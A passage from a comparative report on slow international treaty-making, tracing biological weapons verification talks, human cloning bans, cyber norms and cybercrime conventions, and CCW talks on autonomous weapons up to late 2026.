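### The working group, 2022 to 2026

Governments did not formally take up verification again for 21 years. In December 2022, the parties created a working group to develop measures to strengthen the convention. Its mandate includes "possible legally binding measures" (quoted in Littlewood and Lentzos, 2024) but does not require the parties to negotiate a treaty. The group works by consensus, and in December 2024 one country blocked an agreement on the last evening of the session. A year later the group again had no final report. CBW Events' *The closure of the Eighth Session and some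 reflections* (2026) describes "modest progress" in February 2026.

At the start of the August session, several delegations refused to confirm wording they had already accepted in informal meetings, and the chair, Frederico Duque Estrada Meyer of Brazil, sent everyone home early to think about whether they wanted to be serious. The mood improved later in the week, when diplomats moved into small groups. By the end, according to CBW Events, they had agreed, formally or informally, on 93.5 percent of the draft report.

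That figure overstates how close the group was to success. All agreement is provisional until states accept the whole report, and the remaining text included the oldest disputes, such as whether exporting countries may refuse to sell biological equipment. The United States had also questioned the words "legally-binding" in the part on verification, and Russia and Iran had raised objections at recent sessions.

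The draft report would create one body to advise on science and another to help countries with peaceful uses of biology. On verification it would only set up another working group, so even full agreement would leave a binding system some way off. Leonardo Bencini, the Italian diplomat who presided over the 2022 conference, warned in August that without agreement the whole process might collapse. A few delegates had already begun to wonder whether a different forum might work better, and Guthrie thought the 1925 Geneva Protocol would be an obvious choice.

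The group opened its final session on 7 December 2026 and had five days to finish its work ahead of a 2027 conference of all parties. *AI boosting biological weapons threat* (Hürriyet Daily News) reports that UN Secretary-General António Guterres urged the delegates to reach consensus and warned that artificial intelligence and other advances were making biology's destructive power more accessible. The convention had 189 parties by May 2025, according to *50 Years of the Biological Weapons Convention* (2025). It still has no inspectors, almost 32 years after talks on a protocol began.

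## Human cloning, 1997 to 2026

In February 1997, scientists at the Roslin Institute, near Edinburgh, announced that they had cloned a sheep, Dolly, from an adult ewe's cell. Nobody knew whether the method would work in humans, but almost every government that spoke on the subject opposed trying it. European states opened a treaty against human cloning for signature less than eleven months after the announcement. The United Nations began work on a worldwide treaty in 2001 but settled in 2005 for a declaration, which fewer than half of its members voted for.

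| Counting from | European protocol: years to signature | Years to entry into force | Worldwide treaty: years waited by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Announcement of Dolly, February 1997 | 0.9 | 4.0 | 29.8 |
| UNESCO declaration, 11 November 1997 | 0.2 | 3.3 | 29.1 |
| General Assembly resolution, 12 December 2001 | – | – | 25.0 |

The count starts with UNESCO's *Universal Declaration on the Human Genome and Human Rights*, which the agency's member states adopted by acclamation in 1997. The World Health Assembly had already called cloning people unacceptable in May of that year, so applying the counting rule strictly would add six months.

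The main figure for this case is the open wait of 29.1 years, because UNESCO's principles were meant for every country and no worldwide treaty has followed. The 0.2 years for the European protocol measures only the wait for a signing ceremony, because European ministers had approved the protocol a few days before UNESCO adopted its declaration. That figure would make cloning by far the fastest of the eight cases, but the 0.9 years from Dolly is a fairer measure of how fast the ministers worked.

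### A European ban within a year

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the European Union, had already spent several years on a Convention on Human Rights and Biomedicine, which opened for signature in Oviedo, Spain, on 4 April 1997, about six weeks after the news about Dolly. The convention did not mention cloning, but it prohibited the creation of human embryos for research. The drafters therefore only had to add a protocol to a finished treaty. Heads of government asked for one at a summit in October, and 19 states signed it in Paris on 12 January 1998.

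The main rule of the Council of Europe's *Additional Protocol to the Convention for the Protection of Human Rights* (1998) prohibits any attempt to produce a person "genetically identical" to someone else, alive or dead. The protocol defines this as having the same genes in the cell nucleus. The definition covers the method that produced Dolly, in which scientists replace an egg's nucleus with one from a body cell and prompt the egg to develop. A definition based on all genes would have left a loophole, because the few genes outside the nucleus may come from the egg donor.

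Reproductive cloning and research cloning begin with the same steps. In reproductive cloning, a doctor would then place the embryo in a womb. In research cloning, scientists let the embryo grow for a few days and then take stem cells from it, which destroys it. They hoped such cells could one day supply tissue that a patient's body would not reject.

The protocol's drafters avoided an argument about research cloning. According to the Council of Europe's *Explanatory Report to the Additional Protocol* (1998), they took no specific stand on cloning cells and tissue for medical research, and planned to deal with embryonic cells in a later protocol on embryos. The Council has since completed protocols on transplants, medical research and genetic testing, but not the one on embryos. The drafters also let each country define "human being". The Netherlands declared on signing that it understood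 the term to mean only someone who has been born.

The protocol needed five ratifications, four of them by member states, to enter into force. Georgia was the fifth to ratify, in November 2000, and the protocol took effect on 1 March 2001.

### From a convention to a declaration at the UN

UNESCO had started work on its genome declaration in 1993, and most of the text dealt with matters such as consent and genetic discrimination. After Dolly, the drafters added reproductive cloning as an example of a practice that states should not permit. UNESCO described the declaration as a "moral commitment". Governments could accept it easily because it did not bind them and did not mention research cloning.

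In August 2001 France and Germany asked the UN General Assembly to prepare a convention against reproductive cloning. Earlier that year, two fertility doctors had announced plans to clone babies for infertile couples. On 12 December the Assembly set up a committee, open to all member states, to draw up a negotiating mandate. The UN chronology *Ad Hoc Committee on an International Convention against the Reproductive Cloning* shows that states never agreed on a mandate, so formal negotiations on a treaty text never began.

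France and Germany wanted to ban reproductive cloning first and discuss other kinds later. The United States, Spain, Costa Rica and others insisted on banning research cloning in the same treaty. By the autumn of 2003 each camp had a draft resolution. The total ban had 45 sponsors, including the United States, Italy and many smaller countries in Africa, Latin America and the Pacific. The narrower ban had 14, including Belgium, Brazil, Britain, China and Japan, and let each country decide whether to ban, suspend or regulate research cloning.

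The Assembly's legal committee did not vote on either draft. On 6 November Iran, on behalf of the Organization of the Islamic Conference, moved to postpone the debate for two years, and the motion passed by a single vote. Britain, China, France, Germany and Japan all voted for the delay, presumably because they feared that the total ban would pass. The Assembly then shortened the delay to one year, but neither camp had changed its position by autumn 2004. That November, delegates gave up on a convention and agreed to work on a declaration that Italy had proposed.

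| Date | Question | For | Against | Abstaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 November 2003 | Postpone the debate (committee) | 80 | 79 | 15 |
| 18 February 2005 | Approve the declaration (committee) | 71 | 35 | 43 |
| 8 March 2005 | Adopt the declaration (General Assembly) | 84 | 34 | 37 |

The UN General Assembly's *United Nations Declaration on Human Cloning* (2005) was supposed to be easier to agree on than a treaty, but only 44 percent of the UN's 191 members voted for it. It called on countries to ban every kind of human cloning "inasmuch as" cloning conflicts with human dignity and with protecting human life, according to UN News' *UN committee approves international declaration against human cloning*. Opponents of research cloning could read this as a total ban, while governments that considered such research compatible with human dignity could read it as a ban only on cloning babies.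 Britain still voted against the declaration, and its ambassador said the result would not affect British stem-cell research.

France and Germany had asked for the convention together, but Germany voted for the declaration and France voted against it. Spain had sponsored the total ban in 2003 but voted against the declaration after a change of government. Belgium, Canada, China, India, Japan and South Korea also voted no. The UN therefore ended with less visible agreement than UNESCO had in 1997, when nobody objected to a narrower text.

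### Why they could not ban what nearly all of them opposed

In the earlier cases, states often reached a treaty by leaving out whatever they disagreed about. The Partial Test Ban Treaty exempted underground explosions, and the Biological Weapons Convention came after negotiators set chemical weapons aside. Belgium and its partners proposed the same approach for cloning. Their treaty would have left every country free to ban research cloning at home, so in their view the other side would lose nothing by accepting it.

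Governments that supported the total ban saw a treaty against only reproductive cloning as a defeat, because it would leave out research. Many of them regarded an embryo as a human life and thought such a treaty would imply UN approval for creating and destroying embryos. It might even have required laboratories to destroy every embryo they cloned. These governments also had a practical argument, which is harder to dismiss, that once laboratories held cloned embryos, inspectors would have trouble making sure no doctor implanted one.

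Majority voting would not have solved this. If one or two delegations had voted differently in November 2003, the Assembly might have ordered work on a total ban. But Britain, which had authorised research cloning in 2001, and other countries with similar research would very likely have refused to join. The narrower treaty would have been more useful, because it could have bound the countries whose scientists knew how to clone embryos. Its sponsors could have negotiated it among themselves outside the UN, but they didn't try, which suggests they thought they could manage without it.

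Governments had some reason to think a binding treaty was not urgent, since many already had national bans and nobody had shown that a person could be cloned. Clonaid, a company linked to a religious movement, announced a cloned baby in December 2002 but never produced any evidence. In 2006 and 2007, the Japanese scientist Shinya Yamanaka and other researchers found ways to turn ordinary body cells into cells very like embryonic stem cells. This removed much of the medical case for research cloning and some of the reason for the dispute over it, but by then few governments were interested in reopening the subject. UNESCO's bioethics committee recommended a binding ban on reproductive cloning in 2015, but no negotiations followed.

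### What the European protocol is worth

The Council of Europe calls its protocol the first and only binding international instrument on human cloning. The Council's *Chart of signatures and ratifications* (2025) shows how many countries it binds.

| Position on the protocol, November 2025 | States |
|---|---|
| Ratified | 24 states, including Greece, Norway, Portugal, Spain, Switzerland and Türkiye |
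| Signed but never ratified | Denmark, France, Italy, Luxembourg, the Netherlands, Poland, San Marino, Sweden, Ukraine |
| Never signed | Others, including Britain, Canada, Germany, Japan, Russia and the United States |

China and South Korea, which also had active cloning research, did not help draft the biomedicine convention and have not joined it. Most of the countries best able to clone a human embryo are therefore outside the protocol.

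A state has to ratify the parent convention before it can ratify the protocol, which kept some countries out. Laurance reported in *The Independent* in January 1998 that Britain supported the cloning ban but could not sign it because it had not signed the convention. The British government was then still consulting on the convention, and it has never signed. British law allows scientists to create embryos for research, which the convention forbids. Germany had nearly the opposite objection, that the convention's protections were too weak. The disagreement that stopped the UN also existed in Europe, but European states that objected could stay out without stopping the others.

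Many states outside the protocol also ban reproductive cloning. A British official told Laurance that national law already prohibited it, and Germany, France, Japan, Canada and South Korea have banned it too. The United States has no federal ban, although some of its states have their own. For most of its parties, then, the protocol mainly makes it harder to allow reproductive cloning later, and only slightly, since a party can leave with a little over three months' notice. No inspectors check whether clinics comply.

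Nobody has produced a confirmed human clone in any country, whether or not it joined the protocol. National laws, technical difficulty and a lack of customers could each explain this, so there is no good way to tell how much the protocol contributed. The protocol does show that a regional body can write a treaty quickly, and the Council of Europe has since concluded one on AI. The cloning protocol is weaker evidence that the countries leading in a technology will join such a treaty.

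### Gene editing since 2018

In November 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose genes he had edited when they were embryos. He had tried to disable a gene that HIV uses to enter cells. Wits University's *South Africa weighs the science and ethics of heritable genome editing* (2026) notes that there is no proof that the experiment protected the twins from HIV. Changes to an embryo's genes can pass to the person's descendants, unlike changes made by gene therapy to a patient's own cells. A Chinese court later sentenced He to three years in prison.

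In Europe, Article 13 of the biomedicine convention already forbade changes to the human genome that were meant to pass to descendants, and 31 states had ratified the convention by November 2025. The 2005 UN declaration had also asked countries to prohibit genetic engineering techniques that might be contrary to human dignity, but it did not specify which ones.

Most of the main proposals since 2018 have not called for a treaty. In March 2019, 18 scientists and ethicists called in *Nature* for a moratorium in which governments would voluntarily promise not to allow heritable editing for a fixed period, perhaps five years. After that, each country could decide for itself. In 2021, a World Health Organization committee recommended a register of experiments and a way to report illicit ones. In May 2025, three professional bodies for cell and gene therapy proposed a ten-year moratorium.

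As of December 2026, no UN body appears to be negotiating a binding text on heritable editing or cloning. A cloned sheep led to a European treaty in under eleven months, but the birth of genetically edited children has not led to a new treaty in eight years. One reason is that many European states already had a rule on heritable editing. Another may be that governments elsewhere see no need for a treaty, since according to Wits University no country's law explicitly permits heritable editing.

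However, a country may neither explicitly permit heritable editing nor clearly prohibit it. South African law bans reproductive cloning, but lawyers disagree about whether the same section covers editing. The country's health research ethics council withdrew its guidelines on the subject in 2025 after scientists, lawyers and patient advocates raised concerns. A wider consultation began in October 2026.

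The technology is also improving. The Irish Times' *Recent advances in human embryo gene editing raise more questions* (2026) describes work with a newer technique that may make embryo engineering possible. Safety is still a serious obstacle, because scientists can test only a sample of an embryo's cells without destroying it, and the untested cells may lack the edit.

Lainie Friedman Ross and Emily Packard Dawson want enforceable international rules before clinics start to offer heritable gene editing. According to *Rochester bioethicist urges rules before heritable gene editing advances* (2026), they worry that commercial interest is moving faster than oversight, and that US limits on federal funding have left much of the embryo research to private companies. They also want any framework to consider the moral status of embryos, the question governments could not agree on at the UN between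 2002 and 2005.

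## Cyber norms and cybercrime, 1998 to 2026

States have never begun negotiating a treaty on what they may do to each other through computer networks, such as whether they may sabotage a power grid. The UN General Assembly adopted a resolution on the subject in 1998 and endorsed eleven voluntary norms in 2015. States have written two treaties on a separate subject, how their police forces can work together against people who use computers to steal, defraud or abuse. These treaties opened for signature in 2001 and 2025.

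| Subject | Counting from | Years to signature | Years to entry into force |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conduct of states | General Assembly resolution, 4 December 1998 | None after 28.0 | – |
| Conduct of states | Endorsement of the eleven norms, 23 December 2015 | None after 11.0 | – |
| Crime: Budapest Convention | Council of Europe recommendation, 13 September 1989 | 12.2 | 14.8 |
| Crime: Budapest Convention | Start of drafting, February 1997 | 4.8 | 7.4 |
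| Crime: UN convention | General Assembly mandate, 27 December 2019 | 5.8 | Not in force |

The main figure for this case is 28.0 years, the time since the 1998 resolution without a binding treaty on the conduct of states. The resolution is a weak starting point because the General Assembly mostly asked governments for their opinions. If the starting text must contain actual rules, the count should begin in 2015. The 1998 resolution also mentioned criminal misuse of computers, so a generous count could end with the UN cybercrime convention, after 26.9 years. But that convention does not regulate what governments do to each other, which was Russia's main concern in 1998.

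### From a Russian resolution to eleven norms

Russia submitted a draft resolution on information security in the autumn of 1998, and the UN General Assembly adopted it without a vote. The Assembly invited governments to send in their views on threats to information systems and on whether to develop international principles. The United States saw little need for new rules, and from 2005 to 2008 it voted against Russia's annual resolution.

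Most of the bargaining took place in small Groups of Governmental Experts. The UN set up six of them between 2004 and 2019, each with between 15 and 25 members. They met in private and could issue a report only by consensus. The first group ended in 2005 without a report. The third agreed in 2013 that international law, and in particular the UN Charter, applies to what states do through computer networks. In July 2015 the fourth group, with 20 members, listed eleven norms of responsible behaviour.

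Under three of the norms, states should not damage another country's critical infrastructure, attack the emergency teams that respond to computer incidents or knowingly let others use their territory for wrongful acts. Under the other eight, states should cooperate on security, weigh all the evidence before blaming anyone for an attack, help each other against criminals and terrorists, respect human rights online, protect their own infrastructure, answer requests for help, keep supply chains secure and report flaws in software.

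The experts used "should" in all eleven norms and called them voluntary. On 23 December 2015 the UN General Assembly called on all states to be guided by the experts' report. The same day, hackers cut power to about 225,000 customers in western Ukraine. American prosecutors later charged Russian military intelligence officers with the attack.

### The breakdown of 2017 and two rival forums

The fifth group, with 25 members, ended in June 2017 without agreeing on how international law applies in cyberspace. Western experts wanted the report to mention self-defence, countermeasures (otherwise unlawful steps a state may take in response to a wrong) and international humanitarian law, which governs conduct in armed conflict. Cuba's expert objected that this would turn cyberspace into a theatre of war and let powerful states answer a computer attack with force. The American expert, Michele Markoff,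 replied that governments unwilling to affirm these rules seemed to believe they could act without limits.

In 2018 the Assembly approved two new forums. It voted 119 to 46 for a Russian proposal for a working group open to every UN member, and 138 to 12 for an American proposal for another expert group. Many states voted for both. The two forums did less harm than diplomats had feared, since both produced consensus reports in 2021 and reaffirmed the eleven norms. The open format then replaced the expert groups, and a second working group met from 2021 to 2025.

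### A permanent forum with the same disagreement

The second working group adopted its final report by consensus on 11 July 2025. *Unpacking Open Ended Working Group on ICT Security* (2026), a study by the UN's disarmament research institute, UNIDIR, presents this as evidence that multilateral diplomacy can still succeed. The states reached consensus partly by leaving subjects out of the report. A year later Switzerland, speaking for 33 countries, complained that the report did not explicitly mention humanitarian law, which had divided the experts in 2017.

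The main result was a permanent successor, the Global Mechanism. It has a yearly plenary meeting, two thematic groups for less formal discussion and a review conference every fifth year. It first met in March 2026 to organise its work. According to Digital Watch's *UN kicks off Global Mechanism on ICT security, road ahead murky*, Russia and Iran argued that one item on the draft agenda did not accurately reflect the mandate, the European Union and Canada refused to change the item, and the United States reserved its position. Delegates adopted an agenda in July, at the first full session. UNODA lists the thematic groups' first meetings for 7 to 11 December.

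EU Cyber Direct's *The permanent turn of the UN Global Mechanism on ICT Security* points out that the new body inherited the old dispute over a treaty and decides by consensus. It also lacks the closing deadline that pushed delegates in the working group to compromise. Any state could exclude an outside organisation by objecting, without giving a reason, and states blocked 50 of the 92 that applied.

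### A treaty, or the law as it stands

The United Nations' *Substantive Plenary Session of the new Global Mechanism* (2026) is a transcript of the plenary's morning meeting on international law on 22 July 2026. Five of the 45 speakers, those from Russia, China, Iran, Cuba and Venezuela, called for new binding rules. The Russian delegate argued that states may observe voluntary rules, but that "only obligations under international treaties can be implemented." Russia has outlined such a treaty, and China called the outline a very good basis for discussion. Iran added that general principles leave many questions unanswered because attacks are anonymous, cross borders and often involve private companies.

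South Korea replied that existing law is a sufficient foundation, and Israel saw no need for a treaty. Ireland called new rules premature, arguing that differences in how states understand the law do not necessarily mean it has serious gaps. Ukraine opposed any new rules, binding or not. The French delegate regretted that the strongest supporters of a treaty were breaking existing law, a reference to Russia's invasion of Ukraine.

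The United States and its allies have long had two further objections, the first being that a treaty would be hard to verify. Inspectors can count missiles, but a cyberweapon is software that an agency can copy in seconds and hide anywhere. Security staff use much the same tools to test their own networks. Attackers also route their work through other people's computers or leave it to criminal gangs, so proving who broke a treaty could take months.

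The second objection is to Russia's definition of "information security." Western governments see the subject mainly as the safety of machines and data, while Russia and China also include the content that passes through them. Critics fear that a treaty based on this broader definition would give governments an excuse to censor foreign news and domestic opposition.

Several developing countries took a position between the two camps. Brazil saw no contradiction between applying existing law and adding special rules later. Cameroon and Malawi would consider a treaty if states first identified real gaps. Kiribati, which had sent three people, asked for patience. Its delegate said that three years of talks on the cybercrime convention had taken up nearly all the country's diplomatic capacity and left its networks at home no better defended.

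States have also been slow to clarify how existing law applies. Khotcholava (2026) reports in *The future of international law in cyberspace needs more diverse voices* that only 37 states had published national positions by October 2026. Estonia's figure of more than 100 includes countries covered only by the joint positions of the African Union and the European Union. Thirteen years after the agreement that the law applies, governments still disagree about basic questions, such as when interference in another country's networks becomes unlawful coercion.

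### The Budapest Convention

The Council of Europe recommended common rules on computer crime to its members in 1989. In February 1997 it set up a committee to write a treaty, and four non-members, Canada, Japan, South Africa and the United States, took part. The Convention on Cybercrime opened for signature in Budapest on 23 November 2001, and 30 states signed that day. It needed only five ratifications to enter into force, at least three of them from Council members, and did so on 1 July 2004.

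Parties to the Budapest Convention must criminalize hacking, computer fraud and distributing images of child sexual abuse, among other acts. They must also give their police legal powers to preserve and collect electronic evidence, and run a 24-hour contact point for requests from abroad. A hacker's traces may survive for only a few days on a foreign server, so a request that takes months is often useless.

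Countries outside Europe can join the treaty if the existing parties agree to invite them. It had 82 parties on 2 June 2026, according to the Council of Europe's *State of signatures, ratifications and accessions to the Convention on Cybercrime* (2026), with Papua New Guinea among the latest to join. Russia never signed, although it belonged to the Council until 2022. It objected to a clause that lets investigators obtain data stored in another country without asking that country's government, if someone with the lawful authority to disclose the data consents. China and India have not joined either.

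### The UN Convention against Cybercrime

Russia circulated its own draft UN treaty in 2017. On 27 December 2019 the General Assembly voted 79 to 60, with 33 abstentions, to begin work on a treaty. The United States and the European Union voted against, mainly because they considered the Budapest Convention sufficient and distrusted Russia's intentions. After losing the vote, they joined the negotiations and tried to narrow the text.

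Meduza's *Russia asked the UN for a treaty against ‘extremism,’ ‘subversion’* reports that Russia sought to include political offences in the UN cybercrime treaty but got a treaty on hacking and fraud. The final text defines eleven kinds of offence, including sexual crimes against children and sharing intimate images without consent. The UN General Assembly adopted it without a vote on 24 December 2024. The Dutch Treaty Database's *United Nations Convention against Cybercrime* lists 72 signatories, including the European Union, from the ceremony in Hanoi on 25 and 26 October 2025.

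The convention needs 40 ratifications to enter into force. After the signing in Hanoi, the Global Initiative Against Transnational Organized Crime, a research organisation, said this "should not take long." *The Much-Criticized UN Cybercrime Convention Could Get Worse* (Propp, 2026) lists 96 signatories as of 4 December 2026 but only three ratifications, by Qatar, Azerbaijan and Vietnam. India, Norway and the Netherlands signed in September, while the United States has not signed. Three ratifications in 13 months is slow, but the Budapest Convention took more than two years to get five. Qatar ratified with a reservation that it is not bound by the articles on child sexual abuse material, grooming and intimate images.

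Human-rights groups and technology companies object mainly to the convention's reach beyond those eleven offences. Governments can use it to request electronic evidence of any "serious crime," defined as an offence with a maximum sentence of at least four years in prison. In some countries, criticising the government is such an offence. The convention also leaves most safeguards on surveillance to national law, and critics worry that prosecutors could use the hacking offences against researchers who look for security flaws.

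Supporters point out that the convention forbids any interpretation that would permit the suppression of human rights, and that a government can refuse a request it believes is meant to punish someone for political opinions. Iran tried to delete the first protection in August 2024 and lost by 102 votes to 23. The protections should help people whose data is in a country willing to use them, but they are less useful to someone whose own government asks a friendly one for help.

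States are already discussing adding offences to the UN Cybercrime Convention, and a UN committee is due to meet in January 2027 to consider negotiating a protocol. Anjum and Abdalla (2026), in *What Will a Supplementary Protocol to the UN Cybercrime Convention Achieve?*, describe a Chinese proposal that would make it a crime to spread false information deliberately with artificial intelligence. Russia's proposal covers extremism, statements about history and any other unlawful act that causes substantial harm. The European Union, Britain, Norway and New Zealand want proof of a gap in the law before adding anything. In January 2026 the parties to these talks also failed to agree on the role of civil society groups at the convention's future conferences.

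### Why only the criminal subject produced treaties

A cybercrime treaty mostly restrains private people and helps the governments that join it catch offenders. A treaty on state conduct would restrain the governments' own armed forces and intelligence services. Britain's delegate told the July plenary that states have a right to use cyber capabilities within the limits of international law, and many other states are building them. Unlike the 1967 ban on nuclear weapons in orbit, a treaty on state conduct would require governments to give up something they already use.

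Police cooperation is also easier to check than restraint in state cyber operations. A prosecutor who asks another country for bank records knows whether they arrive, and a government that never helps can expect less help in return. A victim of state sabotage may not know who did it. Ease of checking probably matters less than the military value of cyber tools, since governments accepted the Biological Weapons Convention without inspections once they had little use for the weapons.

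The negotiators on crime could also leave out what they disagreed about. Russia dropped the political offences it wanted included, at least for the time being, and the remaining treaty was still worth having. An obvious smaller treaty on state conduct would protect hospitals or power stations from attack, but Western governments say existing law already does this and fear that a new rule would imply it doesn't.

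Procedure explains part of the difference. The cybercrime committee could decide by a two-thirds majority if consensus failed, whereas a single state can block any decision in the Global Mechanism. Russia, which won 119 votes in 2018, might have had enough support to start treaty talks elsewhere. But a treaty on state conduct without the United States and its allies would leave out many of the most capable cyber powers, much as a total ban on cloning would have left out Britain.

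Russia and Iran both cite the UN cybercrime convention as a precedent. Iran's delegate argued in July that nobody would have needed to negotiate a new convention if existing law had been enough. The argument is weaker than it sounds, because police and courts in different countries need matching definitions of crimes and a procedure for sending evidence. General international law provides neither, but it already forbids states to use force against each other by any means. All five governments that called for binding rules on state conduct that morning have signed the cybercrime convention, but by early December none had ratified it.

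## Autonomous weapons, 2013 to 2026

Governments have been discussing autonomous weapons in Geneva since 2014 and still have no treaty on them. The starting text for this case is the eleven guiding principles that the parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) endorsed on 15 November 2019, so the wait for a treaty had reached 7.1 years by December 2026. In November 2026 the same parties failed to agree to negotiate a treaty. They gave a group of experts two more years to write an instrument, without deciding whether it will be binding.

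| Counting from | Years waited by December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Mandate to discuss the subject, 15 November 2013 | 13.1 |
| Eleven guiding principles, 15 November 2019 | 7.1 |
| First General Assembly resolution, 22 December 2023 | 3.0 |

The count does not start with the 2013 decision because that decision only arranged a meeting and contained no principles. But the cyber count starts with a resolution that had almost as little content, so a fair comparison of the two cases should count autonomous weapons from the 2013 decision, which gives 13.1 years.

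### What counts as an autonomous weapon

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the laws of war, gives the simplest definition of autonomous weapons in *A Key Opportunity to Prevent the Development of Unacceptable Autonomous Weapons* (2026): weapons that "select and apply force to targets without human intervention." After a soldier switches the weapon on, its sensors and software determine what it strikes and when, so the soldier may not know either in advance.

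Some fairly old weapons fit this description. Since about 1980, American warships have carried a gun called Phalanx that can track and shoot down incoming missiles by itself. Israel's Harpy, a small drone from the 1990s, circles over an area until it detects an enemy radar, then dives into the radar. A government that owns such weapons will want either a narrower definition or rules that let it keep them.

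China proposed a very narrow definition of autonomous weapons in 2018. To qualify, a weapon would have to be lethal, act without human intervention throughout its mission, be impossible to stop once started, strike indiscriminately and learn in ways that go beyond what its makers expected. Hardly any army would want such a weapon, so governments would give up almost nothing by banning it.

In September 2026, the CCW's expert group settled on a description of autonomous weapons closer to the ICRC's. According to 日本時事新聞's *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず 28年までルールの文書づくり続く* (2026), a Japanese news report on the adopted texts, it covers weapons that can identify, select and attack targets without an operator's intervention and can cause death. It excludes cases where the person planning or carrying out the attack chooses the specific target and the timing.

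That exception could be hard to apply. Suppose an operator picks out a tank on a screen, the enemy jams the radio link, and the drone flies the last kilometre alone. A human chose the target, so the drone probably falls outside the description. That is much less clear if the drone loses the tank in smoke and hits a similar vehicle nearby.

### The forum and its consensus rule

The CCW is a framework convention from 1980 on weapons that cause unnecessary suffering or strike indiscriminately. Its parties add a protocol for each kind of weapon they agree to restrict. They have adopted five so far, and the latest, on explosives left behind after wars, dates from 2003 (Løvold, 2026, *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*).

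The convention's 128 parties, which include the United States, Russia, China, India and Israel, decide by consensus. A protocol binds only the states that accept it, so a government that dislikes one could let it pass and stay out. The United States and Russia have not been willing to do that for autonomous weapons, presumably because a protocol would still put pressure on them and might restrict their allies.

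### From informal talks to a set of elements

Autonomous weapons first came up at the UN Human Rights Council. In November 2013 the CCW's parties agreed to take up the subject, and they held a four-day informal meeting in May 2014 and two more meetings in 2015 and 2016. In December 2016 they created a Group of Governmental Experts, open to all parties, which first met in November 2017.

The group's eleven guiding principles of 2019 say that humanitarian law applies fully to these weapons and that humans remain responsible for using them, because accountability cannot pass to a machine. Most of the others cover topics such as legal reviews of new weapons, security against hackers and terrorists, and the protection of peaceful technology. One describes the CCW as an appropriate forum for the subject, and none prohibits any weapon.

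In December 2021 the parties could not agree to begin treaty negotiations, which Russia and the United States, among others, opposed. Several governments then proposed compromises. In 2022 France, Germany and other European states proposed outlawing weapons that operate completely outside human control and regulating the rest. In 2023 Britain, the United States, Japan and others submitted draft articles that largely restated existing law.

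In July 2023 UN Secretary-General António Guterres called for a binding treaty by 2026, and he repeated the call with the ICRC's president in October. The General Assembly took up its first resolution on the subject that autumn. Austria introduced it, and the ICRC records that 164 states supported it. The CCW's parties responded in November with a more modest task. They gave their expert group until the end of 2026 to formulate by consensus "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature" (UNODA, 2025).

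The Dutch chair wrote a draft and revised it from session to session. In September 2025, Brazil said on behalf of 42 countries that they were ready to negotiate from this text. A year later the number had risen to more than 70, according to *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026) by Automated Decision Research, the research team of the campaign group Stop Killer Robots.

The expert group adopted its report on 4 September 2026. It asks states to keep autonomous weapons under responsible human command, limit the types of target and the duration and area of operations, and ensure the weapons can be switched off where feasible. It also recommends precautions against biased data and against operators trusting machines too readily. But the experts had not agreed on what to ban. Løvold (2026) writes in *Cross-regional group of seven moves to launch AI weapons treaty talks* that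 American and Russian delegates had deleted or weakened widely supported provisions.

The ICRC wanted a treaty to ban weapons whose effects the operator cannot predict and weapons that deliberately target people, according to Jurist's *Autonomous weapons prompt renewed push for binding global rules* (2026). The ban on unpredictable weapons had broad support among the experts, but their report did not include it.

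### What each side wanted in November 2026

The review conference opened in Geneva on 16 November. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had proposed to negotiate a protocol within a year. Ambassador Elmer Schialer of Peru, who was to chair one of the conference's committees, offered a slower timetable that would produce a draft protocol in 2028.

The United States argued in a working paper of 4 November that a non-binding document would be best because governments could revise it as technology and tactics changed, and could apply it without waiting for ratifications. The United States added that autonomy can reduce the danger to civilians if armies use it properly, and that nobody had shown a need for new legal limits.

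| | Result | Deadline | Meeting days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven states | Protocol | Draft in 2027 | 25 in 2027 |
| Peru's ambassador | Protocol | Draft in 2028 | 15 a year |
| United States | Non-binding document | First version by the end of 2029, report in 2031 | 10 a year |
| Adopted | Instrument of undecided legal force | Report in 2028 | 10 a year |

Russia also opposed new law, arguing that existing humanitarian law governs these weapons. In an earlier paper, cited in Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026), it argued that any discussion must balance humanitarian concerns against states' defence interests. Much of its resistance was procedural. *Russian bid to sideline the EU threatens to derail AI weapons treaty* (Løvold, 2026) reported on the eve of the conference that diplomats expected Russia to object to speeches by observers such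 as the European Union.

Russia had used this tactic before, when it forced the 2024 annual meeting into an informal format (Varella, 2024, *CCW Meeting Made Informal Due to Russia's Objections to Civil Society*). The 2025 meeting lasted 31 minutes, according to Reaching Critical Will, a disarmament group that follows these talks.

### The conference and the text it adopted

On the first day, Russia blocked the agenda. The parties never adopted the agenda or their rules of procedure, and Reuters' *States Agree to UN Talks Aiming to Regulate 'Killer Robots' by 2028* (2026) reports that they had to cancel some formal meetings. On the last night, diplomats argued for hours over a few words. The conference was due to end on Friday 20 November but finished after four on Saturday morning.

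Russia refused to accept "negotiate", one of the disputed words, in the final report, according to *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026). The expert group will instead "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument". It is to build on its September elements and consider whether humanitarian law needs codifying or developing. In its 2028 report, the group will recommend the instrument's legal form, including whether the parties should adopt it as a binding protocol.

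The experts will meet for ten days a year, starting with sessions on 1 to 5 March and 30 August to 3 September 2027. 日本時事新聞 points out that the deadline came from the Peruvian proposal and the number of meeting days from the American one.

The Swiss president of the conference, Julien Thöni, called this a significant achievement after more than ten years of talks. A diplomat from a country that favours new law told Reuters it was "disappointing but could have been much worse". The ICRC (2026) regretted that the conference had not agreed to "a clear and immediate negotiation mandate".

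The new task is a small advance because the experts must now write the instrument itself, not just list what it might contain. But they still need consensus on both the text and their recommendation about its legal force, so a state that opposed the word "negotiate" in 2026 could block the word "binding" in 2028. Even if the parties adopted a protocol in November 2028, nine years would have passed since the guiding principles.

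### How many states want a treaty

On 29 October, three weeks before the conference, the General Assembly's committee on disarmament called on the CCW's parties to "advance to negotiations on an instrument on lethal autonomous weapons systems." The vote was 163 to 5, with 9 abstentions. The United States, Russia, Israel, Belarus and North Korea voted against, and China abstained.

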